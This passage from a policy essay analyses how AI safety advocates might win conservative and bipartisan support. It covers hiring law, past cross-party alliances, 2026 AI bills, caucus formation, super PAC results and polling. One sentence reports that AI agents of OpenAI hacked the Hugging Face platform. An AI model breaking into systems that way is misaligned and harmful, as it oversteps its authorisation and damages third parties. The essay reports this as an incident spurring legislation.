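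Conservative donors could ease the trust problem, but so far they have given little by the standards of the field. AFPI's initiative comes to roughly $3.3 million a year, less than a third of what Good Ventures gave Horizon in 2023. Conservative donors will also have their own aims, and many made their money in businesses that oppose regulation. Effective altruists could instead give to conservative institutions without conditions and publish the gifts. That would be honest, but it would attract the same accusations Humans First faced.

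### Law, defense and religious networks

Recruiters could also look where conservatives with relevant skills already work. Conservative lawyers know how to write rules that survive in court. Military officers and defense engineers have experience testing dangerous systems, and many already hold the security clearances that classified AI evaluations require. Both groups would need training in AI, but an engineer who has tested missiles could learn to test models far sooner than most legislative aides.

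Religious networks would supply fewer technical people but more advocates whom people trust, such as the church leaders who signed the Humans First letter. Catholic priests, Protestant ministers and rabbis gave blessings at the National Conservatism Conference where the professor spoke. A seminary graduate would be an unlikely choice to run an evaluation but could become a good adviser on children and chatbots.

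Conservative networks take time to enter because a recruiter needs members who will vouch for her, and AI safety groups lack them. These groups might have to pay a respected lawyer or retired officer for a year or two before the first good applicants appeared.

Wider recruiting would also reduce how much a program has to favor conservatives to admit a given number of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fellowship with 20 places gets 1,000 applications, 50 of them from conservatives. If politics played no part and the groups were equally qualified, it would admit one conservative on average. To admit ten, it would have to accept one in five conservatives and one in 95 of everyone else, and would almost certainly reject better candidates. If another 200 conservatives applied, it could admit ten by accepting one in 25 of them.

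### Legal limits on hiring by politics

Federal civil rights law does not generally prohibit private employers from hiring based on political belief, but it does prohibit most of them from hiring based on religion. A secular think tank may therefore advertise in churches but may not reserve a job for a Christian.

State and local laws are often stricter. The District of Columbia, where many of these groups work, forbids discrimination based on political affiliation, which its law defines as belonging to or endorsing a party. An exception lets political organizations prefer people of their own political persuasion. A think tank that doesn't qualify for the exception takes a bigger legal risk by asking for Republicans than by asking for experience with conservative policy, although a court might see the second request as a pretext for the first.

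Government employers have different rules:

- Congressional offices may consider party and "political compatibility" under the Congressional Accountability Act of 1995.
- Federal agencies may not consider party when they fill career jobs, under a 1978 civil service law.
- State and local governments may consider it only where party is a reasonable requirement for the job. The Supreme Court applied this rule to hiring in *Rutan v. Republican Party of Illinois* in 1990.

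When a fellowship places people in both Congress and agencies, only some of its hosts are allowed to ask about party affiliation.

Charities that recruit conservatives also have to consider their tax-exempt status. In 1989 the US Tax Court denied charitable status to the American Campaign Academy, a school for campaign workers, because its graduates overwhelmingly went to work for Republicans and it therefore served the party's private interests. Teaching AI policy is different from teaching people to win elections, and charities may teach from a conservative or progressive point of view. But a charity that trained only Republicans and sent them only to Republican offices could run into the same problem as the academy.

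### Whether to select by politics at all

Political views can be a qualification for an aide who has to defend an AI testing bill to Republican voters. The case for considering them is much weaker when hiring someone to measure whether a model can write malware. Rejecting the better tester because she is a Democrat would be unfair to her and bad for the public.

Asking applicants about their politics will also lead some to pretend to be conservative once conservatives have an advantage, as AE Studio warned. They will take places from honest applicants who have no party or prefer to keep their votes private. Programs can reduce this by asking for evidence that is harder to fake, such as a reference from a Republican employer or published work that conservatives took seriously. But such requirements favor people who already have connections, and would exclude a conservative engineer who has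 never worked in politics.

The Washington Examiner quotes the Bull Moose Project's complaint that safety groups "hire enough Republicans to claim bipartisanship" while Democrats keep control of daily work, money and policy. Where that is true, the conservatives they hire also have a fair grievance, because their employers are using their reputations without giving them a say. A group that hires a conservative for her judgment should tell her who pays her salary before she accepts the job, and should let her change its proposals.

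## What earlier alliances across party lines show

AI safety advocates who want support from both parties can learn from earlier efforts on other issues. Criminal justice reformers won a major federal law in 2018, which passed both chambers with large majorities. Biodefense advocates got a few modest measures into law, while climate advocates lost most of their Republican support within a few years.

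### Alliances built on separate reasons

Bipartisan deals traditionally start with experts and moderates, who work out a compromise and persuade both parties to accept it. In a *transpartisan* alliance, people far from the center support the same policy for different reasons, and nobody has to give up any beliefs. A libertarian may want fewer people in prison because prisons are an expensive government program, a pastor because he believes in redemption, and a civil rights lawyer because she thinks the courts treat Black defendants unfairly.

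In *Can Transpartisan Coalitions Overcome Polarization?*, a study for the think tank New America, Hurlburt and Polimedio (2016) argue that these alliances suit a polarized Congress. A Republican who accepts a compromise with Democrats risks looking weak to her own voters. If well-known conservatives already support the policy, she can present it as a conservative one.

People will consider an unorthodox idea if a leader they trust endorses it, according to *Conservatives Against Incarceration*, Reason's review of a book by political scientists David Dagan and Steven Teles. Dagan and Teles call this "identity vouching." A legislator with no time to study prison sentences can rely on someone who has agreed with her on other issues for twenty years.

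Hurlburt and Polimedio compared four alliances and found them better at stopping policies than at creating new ones. Activists on the right and left both attacked the Common Core, a set of school standards, and seven state legislatures overturned or suspended it. But the activists had no shared alternative, and 42 states were still using the standards in 2016. The alliance against preempting state AI laws is also trying to stop a policy, and its members would find it harder to agree on a federal law.

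### Criminal justice reform

The conservative campaign against mass imprisonment began with Charles Colson, an aide to President Richard Nixon who spent seven months in prison over the Watergate scandal. He became an evangelical Christian and founded a prison ministry in 1976. According to *How Conservatives Turned Against Mass Incarceration* (Dagan and Teles, 2015), his strict views on abortion and gay rights made it hard for other conservatives to dismiss him as soft. His ministry also brought thousands of churchgoers into prisons, where they met prisoners they had been told to fear.

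Pat Nolan, a former Republican leader in the California Assembly, joined Colson after serving 25 months in prison himself. He held lunches for old friends from the conservative movement and recruited them one at a time. They included the anti-tax campaigner Grover Norquist, who had urged Republicans in 1993 to campaign on crime. Norquist said he was willing to listen because the ideas came from people like David Keene, a former head of the American Conservative Union. None of the main conservative advocates was an expert on sentencing. They chose issues that would move conservatives, such as prison rape, and left the technical details to others.

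In 2007, analysts expected Texas's prison population to grow by 14,000 within five years. Republican leaders didn't want to pay for new prisons, so the legislature changed the rules on probation and spent about $240 million on programs such as addiction treatment. Marc Levin of the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, then promoted the results in other states. In 2010 the foundation launched Right on Crime, a campaign whose prominent signatories vouched for prison reform as a conservative cause.

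Much of the money came from outside the conservative movement. The Pew Charitable Trusts, a centrist foundation, supported Nolan's and Levin's advocacy and paid for experts who analyzed states' prison systems. The liberal Public Welfare Foundation also gave money to both men's organizations. Seema Gajwani, who ran its criminal justice program, said that the conservatives "use different words, which is what we want them to do." The funders mostly chose groups that conservatives had already started, let the groups decide what to say and didn't ask for public credit.

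The outside funders had to accept narrower aims in return. The Open Society Institute, founded by the liberal donor George Soros, originally wanted to move money from prisons to schools and clinics in poor neighborhoods. Under Pew, most of the savings stayed within criminal justice and paid for services such as probation. Some liberal reformers complained that the cuts in imprisonment were too small.

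By 2015, Koch Industries on the right and the Ford Foundation on the left were openly funding the same organization, the new Coalition for Public Safety, whose partners ranged from the American Civil Liberties Union to Right on Crime. In the coalition's announcement, *Leading Conservative, Progressive Groups Join Forces to Launch Nation's Largest Coalition* (2015), Norquist stressed the cost to taxpayers, while the civil rights leader Wade Henderson stressed the harm to Black and Latino communities. Right on Crime said that it disagreed with some of its partners about much of what government should do.

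In December 2018 the alliance won its biggest federal victory, the First Step Act. The House passed it by 358 votes to 36 and the Senate by 87 to 12, as Roll Call's *House Approves Criminal Justice Overhaul, Sends to President* (2018) reported. All 12 opponents in the Senate were Republicans, but 38 Republican senators voted for it. Trump's son-in-law, Jared Kushner, championed the bill in the White House, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat now in line to become speaker, backed it in the House. The law shortened some mandatory sentences, gave judges more discretion over nonviolent drug offenders and expanded job training. It was narrower than earlier versions and covered only federal prisons, which hold a small minority of American prisoners.

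In *Why Criminal Justice Reform Still Needs the Right* (Cato Unbound, 2016), Teles expected federal reform to become harder because it had depended on low public concern about crime, and rising murder rates and Trump's "law and order" campaign now threatened it. Trump nonetheless signed the First Step Act in 2018.

But the retreat Teles feared did come after murders rose sharply in 2020. By 2023 Ron DeSantis was promising to repeal the First Step Act, which he called a "jailbreak bill," although he had voted for an earlier version of it. Mike Pence wanted to rethink the law, and Trump rarely mentioned it, according to Weigel's *Donald Trump used to brag about the First Step Act* (2023). In a Gallup poll that year, the share of Americans who thought the country was not tough enough on crime rose for the first time in 30 years, according to Route Fifty's *‘Tough-on-crime’ policies are back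 in some places that had reimagined criminal justice* (2024).

Some states went beyond campaign speeches and reversed their reforms. Louisiana's reforms had cut its prison population by about a third, according to The Marshall Project (2025), and the state's auditor credited them with saving $152.7 million. In 2024, a new Republican governor persuaded the legislature to reverse most of them. According to Reason's *Red States Are Reversing Criminal Justice Reform*, Right on Crime asked legislators to consider the auditor's report first, but they went ahead anyway. Conservative credentials had helped Right on Crime get a hearing when voters were focused on other issues, but they weren't enough to protect the reforms once crime was a winning issue again.

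The First Step Act has so far outlasted the goodwill that produced it. Reformers told Weigel that they were disappointed by the attacks but doubted that opponents could find 60 senators to repeal the law. In Louisiana, a governor and a friendly majority were enough to roll back the state's reforms. An alliance that lasts only a few years can therefore achieve something durable if it passes a federal law in that time.

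Reform also continued in many states. Udi Ofer, who had helped to pass Louisiana's reforms, counted 654 state reform laws between 2021 and 2025, including 115 in 2025, up from 96 the year before. Most of the recent ones were modest, such as lower court fees and help for people leaving prison. In 2025, 19 of the 28 Republican-leaning states passed a reform, as did 17 of the 20 Democratic-leaning ones, so Republicans were still taking part, though somewhat less often. Ofer's article in Just Security, *Criminal Justice Reform Didn’t End — It Decentralized*, also presents it as a sign of bipartisanship that his overall count includes 28 Republican-leaning states and 20 Democratic-leaning ones. With two evenly divided states, that count covers all 50, so it shows only that more states lean Republican.

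Trusted messengers may also deserve less credit than Dagan and Teles give them. According to the review in Reason, Dagan and Teles neglect material interests. Prisons were expensive, and drug laws had begun to send many more white people from rural, Republican areas to prison. Legislators might have changed course for those reasons and welcomed Colson's arguments as a respectable explanation. Dagan and Teles partly agree, since they think conservatives could not have changed their position without the long fall in crime that began in the 1990s. Similarly, a Republican legislator whose constituents lose their jobs to AI may need much less persuading than one who has only heard a briefing.

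### Biodefense

Biodefense, or protection against both natural outbreaks and biological attacks, followed the older model of an alliance led from the center. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense began work in 2014 under Joe Lieberman, a former Democratic senator who had become an independent, and Tom Ridge, a Republican and the first secretary of homeland security. They had standing with officials in both parties but no popular movement behind them.

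The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense had donors with varied motives. Its listed donors include Open Philanthropy, the conservative Smith Richardson Foundation and several companies that sell vaccines or treatments to the government, including Bavarian Nordic and Emergent. The Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, handled the money. Critics would have had trouble presenting the commission as one donor's project, though they could fairly have asked whether the drug companies were funding it so that it would advise the government to buy more drugs.

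The commission's first major report, in 2015, led to two requirements in the defense authorization act, a huge bill that Congress passes every year. The 2017 act required the government to write a national biodefense strategy, which the Trump administration published in 2018. The 2021 act required a yearly account of biodefense spending across all agencies, according to the commission director's testimony to a House subcommittee (George, 2023). The Biden administration updated the strategy and published the first spending account.

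These measures survived changes of president, but they called for agencies to plan and count, not to do anything very expensive. In the same testimony, George said the government had ignored or only partly addressed most of the commission's recommendations before COVID-19. The 2024 edition of the commission's report still contained 36 recommendations, according to the Atlantic Council, which now hosts the commission.

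Then the pandemic turned public health into a partisan issue. Democrats and Republicans fought over masks, vaccine mandates and whether the virus had escaped from a Chinese laboratory. Parts of the main federal law on pandemic preparedness, which both parties had renewed before, expired in September 2023, and Congress did not renew them by the end of 2024. In August 2025 the health department under Robert F. Kennedy Jr. began winding down about $500 million of work on vaccines that use mRNA, the technology behind the COVID-19 vaccines that were developed fastest.

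Biotechnology kept more of its support in both parties when advocates presented it as a contest with China. Legislators who disagreed about vaccines could still agree about Chinese biotechnology companies. Congress created the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology in the annual defense act for 2022. Its members included legislators from both parties, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, chaired it. In April 2025 the commission recommended spending at least $15 billion over five years to keep the United States ahead. Some of its proposals became law that December, again through the defense act.

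This is encouraging for AI safety advocates who describe their work as national security, but it also suggests that doing so could leave some of their goals unmet. A strategy for beating China in biotechnology doesn't replace a vaccine program. Similarly, Congress might agree to protect AI models from Chinese spies while doing nothing about the risk of losing control of the models.

### Climate policy

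Republicans had often supported environmental laws. According to Bean and Teles in *God and Climate*, the major laws of the 1970s and the 1990 revision of the Clean Air Act depended on Republican votes. In 2003 the Republican senator John McCain joined Lieberman in proposing a cap-and-trade system, which would limit greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. The proposal lost 43 to 55, and a revised version lost 38 to 60 two years later. Lieberman had more success with biodefense, which required much less of industry.

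Environmental donors then looked for conservatives who could bring in more Republicans. The most ambitious attempt was the Evangelical Climate Initiative, launched in February 2006 with money from the Hewlett Foundation and the Energy Foundation. Its signatories, who included the California megachurch pastor and bestselling author Rick Warren, described protecting the climate as a Christian duty. Like the criminal justice alliance, the initiative therefore had its own reasons for acting and well-known people to present them.

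The Evangelical Climate Initiative failed within a few years. Bean and Teles (2015), in *Spreading the Gospel of Climate Change*, attribute the failure mainly to the position of evangelicals in the Republican Party. They were one of the party's core groups, as were the coal and oil industries and their business allies, and each group expected the others not to threaten its main interests. Barrett Duke, who directed policy for the Southern Baptists' political arm, recalled that economic conservatives started most of the conversations about the problem. They saw that evangelical support could help pass a law they feared. A rival network of religious leaders soon attacked the initiative.

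Even Colson was among those who objected to Richard Cizik, the chief lobbyist of the National Association of Evangelicals, speaking for evangelicals on climate. His objection suggests that a messenger's standing on one issue does not easily carry over to another. Cizik lost his job in 2008. The immediate cause was an interview in which he supported same-sex civil unions, but his climate work had already made him enemies.

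Bean and Teles distinguish the initiative's "convening power," the ability to bring together famous people, from "mobilized power," an organized base of people willing to fight for a policy. The ministers who signed had little mobilized power. When opponents attacked, they had few church members behind them and hardly knew one another, and several backed away. By contrast, evangelicals who supported prison reform could count on the thousands of volunteers who had worked in prisons.

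Jim Ball, who led the group behind the initiative, estimated that connecting ordinary churchgoers to a policy fight would take three to five years. Few foundations wanted to pay for that. Most preferred to fund a statement or an advertisement supporting a particular bill. One donor admitted that his foundation had treated the project as a tactical move and had not understood evangelicals well enough to foresee the reaction.

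In June 2009 the House passed a cap and trade bill by 219 votes to 212, with eight Republicans in favor. It died in the Senate the following year. Bob Inglis, a conservative Republican from South Carolina, had voted against the bill but proposed a carbon tax that would pay for cuts in other taxes. In June 2010 he lost his primary runoff with about 29 percent of the vote. Other Republicans treated his defeat as a warning against supporting climate policy, though voters had other complaints about him, including his support for the 2008 bank bailout.

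Inglis later founded a group to promote conservative climate policies, and several similar groups followed. These groups have had little effect on the policies that matter most to them. In 2018 the House passed a resolution condemning a carbon tax, and only six Republicans opposed it. No Republicans voted for the large climate law of 2022, and Republicans repealed many of its tax credits in 2025.

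One significant exception came in December 2020, when Trump signed a law, passed with votes from both parties, that sharply reduces hydrofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. Republicans accepted this climate regulation when the industry it covered was in favor. American manufacturers wanted the law because they had already developed replacements.

### Which conditions AI meets

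The table compares the three cases with AI on the conditions that seem to have mattered most. The ratings for AI are judgments about late 2026.

| Condition | Criminal justice | Biodefense | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reasons for a shared policy | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Messengers with standing | Yes | Yes | Yes, until attacked | Some |
| Organized supporters behind them | Yes | No | Few | Few |
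| Low public salience | Mostly, until 2020 | Until 2020 | Less so by 2009 | No |
| No strong industry opposition | Mostly | Yes | No | No |
| Little new regulation | Yes | Yes | No | No, for most safety laws |

AI clearly meets the first condition, since conservatives worried about children, work or China have their own reasons to restrain AI companies. It partly meets the second. Steve Bannon and Josh Hawley have standing with populists, but a business-minded Republican may trust neither, and so far nobody has Colson's reach across the party. The May 2026 letter from Trump's allies depended on its organizers' ability to bring signatories together. The protests against data centers had more local support, but it is unclear how many protesters would turn out to support a law on testing AI models.

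The effect of public attention is harder to judge. Prison reformers benefited from low attention because frightened voters wanted harsher punishment, the opposite of what the reformers proposed. Worried voters in both parties want more regulation of AI, so attention might help safety advocates. But it also gives Democrats a reason to claim the issue and Republicans a reason to attack the Democratic version, as happened with public health after 2020. Advocates would probably do best if voters cared enough to make inaction politically risky and neither party had yet built its identity around the issue.

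Industry opposition is the clearest similarity to climate policy, since AI companies have money and allies in the White House. But the tech right brings Republicans fewer voters than coal and oil did, so the party would lose fewer votes by abandoning it. Some AI companies also want more rules. Advocates should not rely too much on this split within the industry, because several large corporations supported climate legislation in 2007 and it still failed.

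Dagan and Teles admired the transpartisan approach, but they doubted that the success of prison reform would carry over to issues that require more regulation or spending. On those, they wrote, "single-party coalitions are the only way forward." This is one of the best arguments for allying with the left, but it is too sweeping, because both parties have supported some regulation of companies, including the limits on chip exports and the law on hydrofluorocarbons. AI rules that serve national security or that companies want, such as requirements to protect models from theft, should be easier to pass than licensing.

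Prison reformers also needed Republicans more than AI safety advocates do. Teles calculated in 2016 that states fully controlled by Democrats held only about a sixth of the country's prisoners, so reform in those states alone could achieve little. Most leading American AI companies are based in California, where Democrats can regulate them without Republican votes. That advantage would largely disappear if Congress overrode state AI laws, so even committed partisans have reason to keep some Republican allies.

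Time may be the greatest difference between these earlier alliances and AI safety. Colson began his ministry 31 years before the Texas reforms and 42 years before the First Step Act. Most conservative groups working on AI safety started in 2025 or 2026. If Ball's estimate of three to five years applied to them, they would have an organized base between 2028 and 2031. That may be too late for anyone who expects dangerous systems sooner. Donors could save time by supporting conservative organizations that already have members, as Pew did, instead of founding new ones.

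### How much three cases can prove

Three cases chosen after their outcomes were known can't establish what makes an alliance succeed. Even if every condition in the table were a yes or no, the six conditions could combine in 64 ways, and these cases would cover only three. Criminal justice met nearly all the conditions and climate met few, so any of the differences could explain the results. The ratings are also easy to adjust in hindsight. If the First Step Act had failed, Teles's warning about rising murder rates would look like strong evidence that low salience is essential.

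Much of the evidence also comes from the same people. Teles co-wrote New America's studies of both criminal justice and climate and helped steer the wider project. The Hewlett Foundation paid for that project and had funded the evangelical campaign it examined. The conservative Capital Research Center attacked the climate study because New America had received large grants from liberal foundations and because its co-author Lydia Bean was a Democratic candidate in Texas. These are fair reasons for caution, although the study was critical of its funder's strategy.

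A better test would start with a list of every serious attempt at a cross-party alliance over several decades, including forgotten ones. Researchers would rate each attempt on the same conditions, using only documents written before its main vote, then compare the ratings with the results. Until someone does this, the best available guide to the odds is Hurlburt and Polimedio's wider review, which covered many attempts beyond their four main cases. Most of these attempts fell short of what their supporters had hoped, even where conditions looked favorable.

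## What bipartisan work on AI has achieved so far

Cross-party work on AI has followed the pattern that Hurlburt and Polimedio found in other alliances. Republicans and Democrats have together stopped Congress from overriding state AI laws, but they haven't passed a federal law that binds the developers of the most advanced models.

### The 99 to 1 vote on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz turned the ban into a condition for receiving certain federal broadband money. Democrats opposed both versions, so four Republican votes were enough to remove the provision.

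The Republicans who opposed the moratorium had different reasons. Josh Hawley considered it a gift to large technology companies. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, defended their states' right to legislate, and 40 attorneys general from both parties also wrote to Congress. Steve Bannon attacked it on his program.

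Blackburn first negotiated a compromise with Cruz for a five-year moratorium that would have exempted some laws on child safety and artists' likenesses. Critics in both parties said the exemptions were too weak, and she abandoned the deal about a day later. She then joined Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, in proposing to remove the moratorium. The Senate agreed early on July 1, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting no.

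Fewer senators objected than the margin suggests. Cruz voted to remove his own provision once it was certain to fail, and a shorter moratorium might have passed if Blackburn had kept to the deal. A few Republicans decided the result, and most of the others followed.

### Later attempts at preemption

With Trump's encouragement, Republican leaders sought preemption again in November 2025, this time through the annual defense bill. They gave up in early December after members of both parties objected, and Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws days later.

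In 2026 Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte proposed a compromise in which Congress would override many state laws but write its own safety rules. A smaller bill, drawn from a broader package called the Great American AI Act, was introduced in the House in July. The smaller bill would require audits and transparency reports from developers of the most advanced AI, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. By October, Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, considered it politically untenable to override state laws without an equivalent federal standard.

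The alliance against federal preemption of state AI laws has blocked every attempt in Congress so far. But a preemption bill with strong federal rules would divide the alliance, because some members want to protect the states' authority and others mainly want strong rules.

### Federal bills with support from both parties

| Measure | Main supporters | What it does or would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
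| Take It Down Act | Ted Cruz (R), Amy Klobuchar (D) | Bans publishing intimate images without consent, including AI fakes | Law since May 2025 |
| GAIN AI Act | Jim Banks (R), Elizabeth Warren (D) | Gives American buyers priority for advanced chips | Passed the Senate in the 2025 defense bill, then dropped |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Josh Hawley (R), Richard Blumenthal (D) | Requires federal evaluation of advanced models | Introduced |
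| AI Incident Reporting Act | Nathaniel Moran (R) | Requires reports of dangerous capabilities and security breaches | Introduced |
| Kill Switch Act | Moran (R) among the co-sponsors | Requires leading companies to keep the ability to shut down or slow models | Introduced |
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte (R), Lori Trahan (D) | Requires audits and transparency reports | Introduced |

The only law on this list concerns how people use AI. It passed the House by 409 votes to 2, with help from Melania Trump and no serious opposition from industry. It is an achievement for victims of fake images, but it doesn't require companies to test their models for dangerous abilities.

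Moran introduced his incident reporting bill at the end of June 2026, about a month before OpenAI revealed that its agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Irwin reports that no other bill would have forced the company to disclose the attack. Congress therefore had a relevant bill ready when the incident happened, as supporters of early preparation recommend, but still didn't pass it. In December, bills on subjects from copyright to kill switches were waiting in committee, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

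In mid-September, Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led a bipartisan letter urging House leaders to act on AI immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). The following week, while Trump was meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, a group of House moderates from both parties wrote to ask him to seek cooperation with China on testing AI and reporting incidents (Problem Solvers Caucus, 2026). Days later the White House presented its voluntary accord with the industry, but the accord followed months of alarming incidents, so it's hard to credit either letter for it.

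### State laws under each party

The best-known state laws on catastrophic risk came from states that Democrats control. California's 2025 law requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025 (Arizona Capitol Times, 2026).

Republican states have passed laws too, mostly on particular uses of AI. Tennessee's 2024 law protects people's voices from imitation. Utah regulates chatbots that offer mental health support. Texas adopted a broader law in 2025 that bans AI systems designed to encourage self-harm or to discriminate illegally.

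Some Republicans want to go further. Doug Fiefia, a Utah state representative, clashed with the Trump administration over his AI safety proposals but won his race for the state Senate in June 2026, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). His victory shows that, at least in Utah, a Republican can defy the White House on this issue and still win.

The state record gives some support to both sides of the debate over partisan balance. Democrats didn't need Republican votes to pass the California and New York laws, as advocates of a left alliance would expect. But those laws would have been much more vulnerable if Blackburn and a few other Republicans had supported the moratorium. Few of these Republicans were trying to protect rules on catastrophic risk, and they may not vote to extend such rules nationwide.

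### The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus

On November 19, 2026, three House members launched the first congressional caucus devoted to AI safety. The co-chairs are Moran and two Democrats, Beyer and George Whitesides of California. Seven of the 26 founding members are Republicans, three of them from Utah. Counting the co-chairs, the caucus has 21 Democrats and eight Republicans, who make up fewer than one in twenty House Republicans.

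The AI caucus launched by Reps. Whitesides, Moran and Beyer plans to endorse bills, organize briefings after serious incidents and connect offices with outside experts (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI*, 2026). It is a voluntary group and can't send a bill to the floor. The briefings could be useful to members like Moran, who sit on none of the main committees for AI legislation. They would also give trained specialists access to Republican offices that have never hired one.

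Joining the caucus carries little political risk for a member, though probably more for a Republican while Trump dismisses the danger as a hoax. The number of its eight Republicans who co-sponsor a binding bill will be a better measure of the caucus. Democrats can pass such a bill in the House without Republican votes, but they would need about 30 Republicans to override a veto.

### What campaign money achieved in 2026

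AI-focused super PACs spent $72.3 million on the 2026 elections by Gage's count. About $28 million came from groups that want light regulation and $44 million from groups that want more regulation. A second tracker's total is $79 million.

The Public First network tested the bipartisan strategy by backing candidates in both parties. The table covers the general election candidates whom Gage names.

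| Group | Candidates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public First, for Democrats | Rutinel, Poindexter, Brooks, Wiener | All 4 won |
| Public First, for Republicans | Ricketts, De La Cruz, Marques, Singer, Mealer | 1 of 5 won (Ricketts) |
| Leading the Future, for Republicans in close races | Graham, Flint, Buckhout | All 3 lost |
| Tomorrow Together, against Republicans | Husted, Marshall, Ciscomani, Barrett, Van Orden, Bresnahan | All 6 lost |
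| Guardrails Alliance, against four Republicans and a Democrat | Husted, Flint, Feely, Buckhout, Gomez | All 5 lost |

Gage concludes that Public First's bet on Republicans "did not pay off this year." That is true of the seats won, but the result is weak evidence about the strategy because Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. If Democrats won 80 percent of the close races (an invented figure), five Republicans picked at random from those races would win one seat on average, the same number that Public First's Republicans won.

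Republicans backed by the industry-funded Leading the Future did no better than those who supported AI safety, which suggests that supporting AI safety did not cost Republicans votes. Most Republicans on either side of the AI spending fight lost, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The industry's largest expenditure in a close general election was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, who lost the South Carolina Senate race by more than four points, according to Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*.

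Another conservative group, Alliance for a Better Future, supported four Republican Senate candidates who lost, including Susan Collins of Maine. The group launched with a call for tougher AI rules, but Gage lists it among the industry's allies. White (2026) reports in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that one of the group's advertisements in Kansas promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it for their own benefit.

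Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance have the best record, because all ten of their targets lost (Jon Husted appears on both lists). If each of the nine Republicans had the same invented 80 percent chance of losing without the groups' spending, and the races were independent, all nine would have lost about 13 percent of the time. The true chance was probably higher, since a national wave makes candidates lose together and groups like these choose targets who already look weak. The wave can't explain the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, the one Democrat they opposed, but AI money may not have caused it either, since his district leans left and his opponent was further left.

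Even without a wave election, win rates can mislead, because a group can back candidates who were likely to win anyway. The cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC claimed success in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only ten of 18 competitive ones. The same caution applies to Public First's wins. Scott Wiener ran in San Francisco, where a Democrat was almost certain to win. Pete Ricketts, its one successful Republican, received about $270,000 from the network, while crypto groups spent $13.5 million against his opponent.

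Some of Public First's spending on Republicans also had the more limited aim of winning primaries. White reports that its money for Ricketts and Rhett Marques of Alabama went to their primaries, which both won. By July the network had backed candidates in 11 races, and all except Alex Bores had won their primaries, according to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu. Winning a primary can influence a party's position on AI even if the nominee later loses.

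The network also did not spend equally on the two parties. It put about $15 million into Bores's Democratic primary in New York and roughly $2.1 million in total into supporting the Republicans Ricketts, Marques and Scott Singer of Florida. Axios reported that the network's Republican arm had only about $315,000 on hand at the end of June. A fair test of cross-party spending would require more money for Republicans and an election without such a large swing.

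In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), White said the groups want to warn other politicians as well as elect candidates, because the winning side can use its victories as a threat. Leading the Future's threat now looks weak. Hashim and Irwin found that it had spent $200,000 supporting Moran, although he had co-sponsored the Kill Switch Act. It helped defeat Bores, but the Democrat who beat him has endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

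### What voters in each party think

Voters in both parties worried about AI well before the campaign. A Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 adults in June 2025 asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Fifty percent of Republicans, including people who lean Republican, and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned.

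In a Gallup survey of 3,128 adults that spring, 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans chose to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed. The other option was to develop AI as fast as possible, even if that meant fewer rules.

More recently, Newsweek reported on a Quinnipiac poll that found 91 percent of Americans want safety guardrails for AI. Even without a breakdown by party, this total limits how far the parties can differ. If about 30 percent of adults are Republicans and everyone who didn't support guardrails were a Republican, about 70 percent of Republicans would still support them.

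These polls don't show that voters have divided by party over whether to regulate AI, but Pew's earlier results give some reason for caution. In 2021, 45 percent of Republicans and 31 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. By 2025, concern had risen by 20 points among Democrats and five among Republicans, so the parties may have been equally worried that year only because Democrats were overtaking Republicans. The Pew and Gallup surveys also predate Trump's claim that the danger of an AI takeover is a hoax. A voter who favors "guardrails" may still oppose a bill after learning that Bernie Sanders supports it and Trump doesn't.

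Politicians are dividing faster than voters. Between 2020 and 2024, Democrats and their allies ran only two advertisements that mentioned Big Tech, according to Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026). In 2026 Democrats used the theme in 136 races, spending $60 million by some estimates. Tech Oversight campaigns against large technology companies and wants Democrats to keep using the message, so it has reason to stress how well it worked. Most of the advertisements it describes tie Republicans to technology billionaires or data centers, which could make AI regulation look like a Democratic cause.

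Democrats aren't yet the party voters trust on AI. In polling that Smalley cites, 43 percent of voters trusted neither party to manage it. It's also unclear how many votes AI changed. In a poll that Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) cite in *AISN #85*, 56 percent called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more people named corruption, the cost of living or the Iran war.

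### Staff work, public anger, incidents and money

The Senate rejected the moratorium a month before Leading the Future launched and a year before the Hugging Face attack, so neither the big AI campaign money nor that incident can explain the vote. Anger about children's safety, musicians' interests and governors' defense of their own powers explain it better. AI safety groups also lobbied against the moratorium, but these other concerns gave Republican senators reasons to oppose it that had nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

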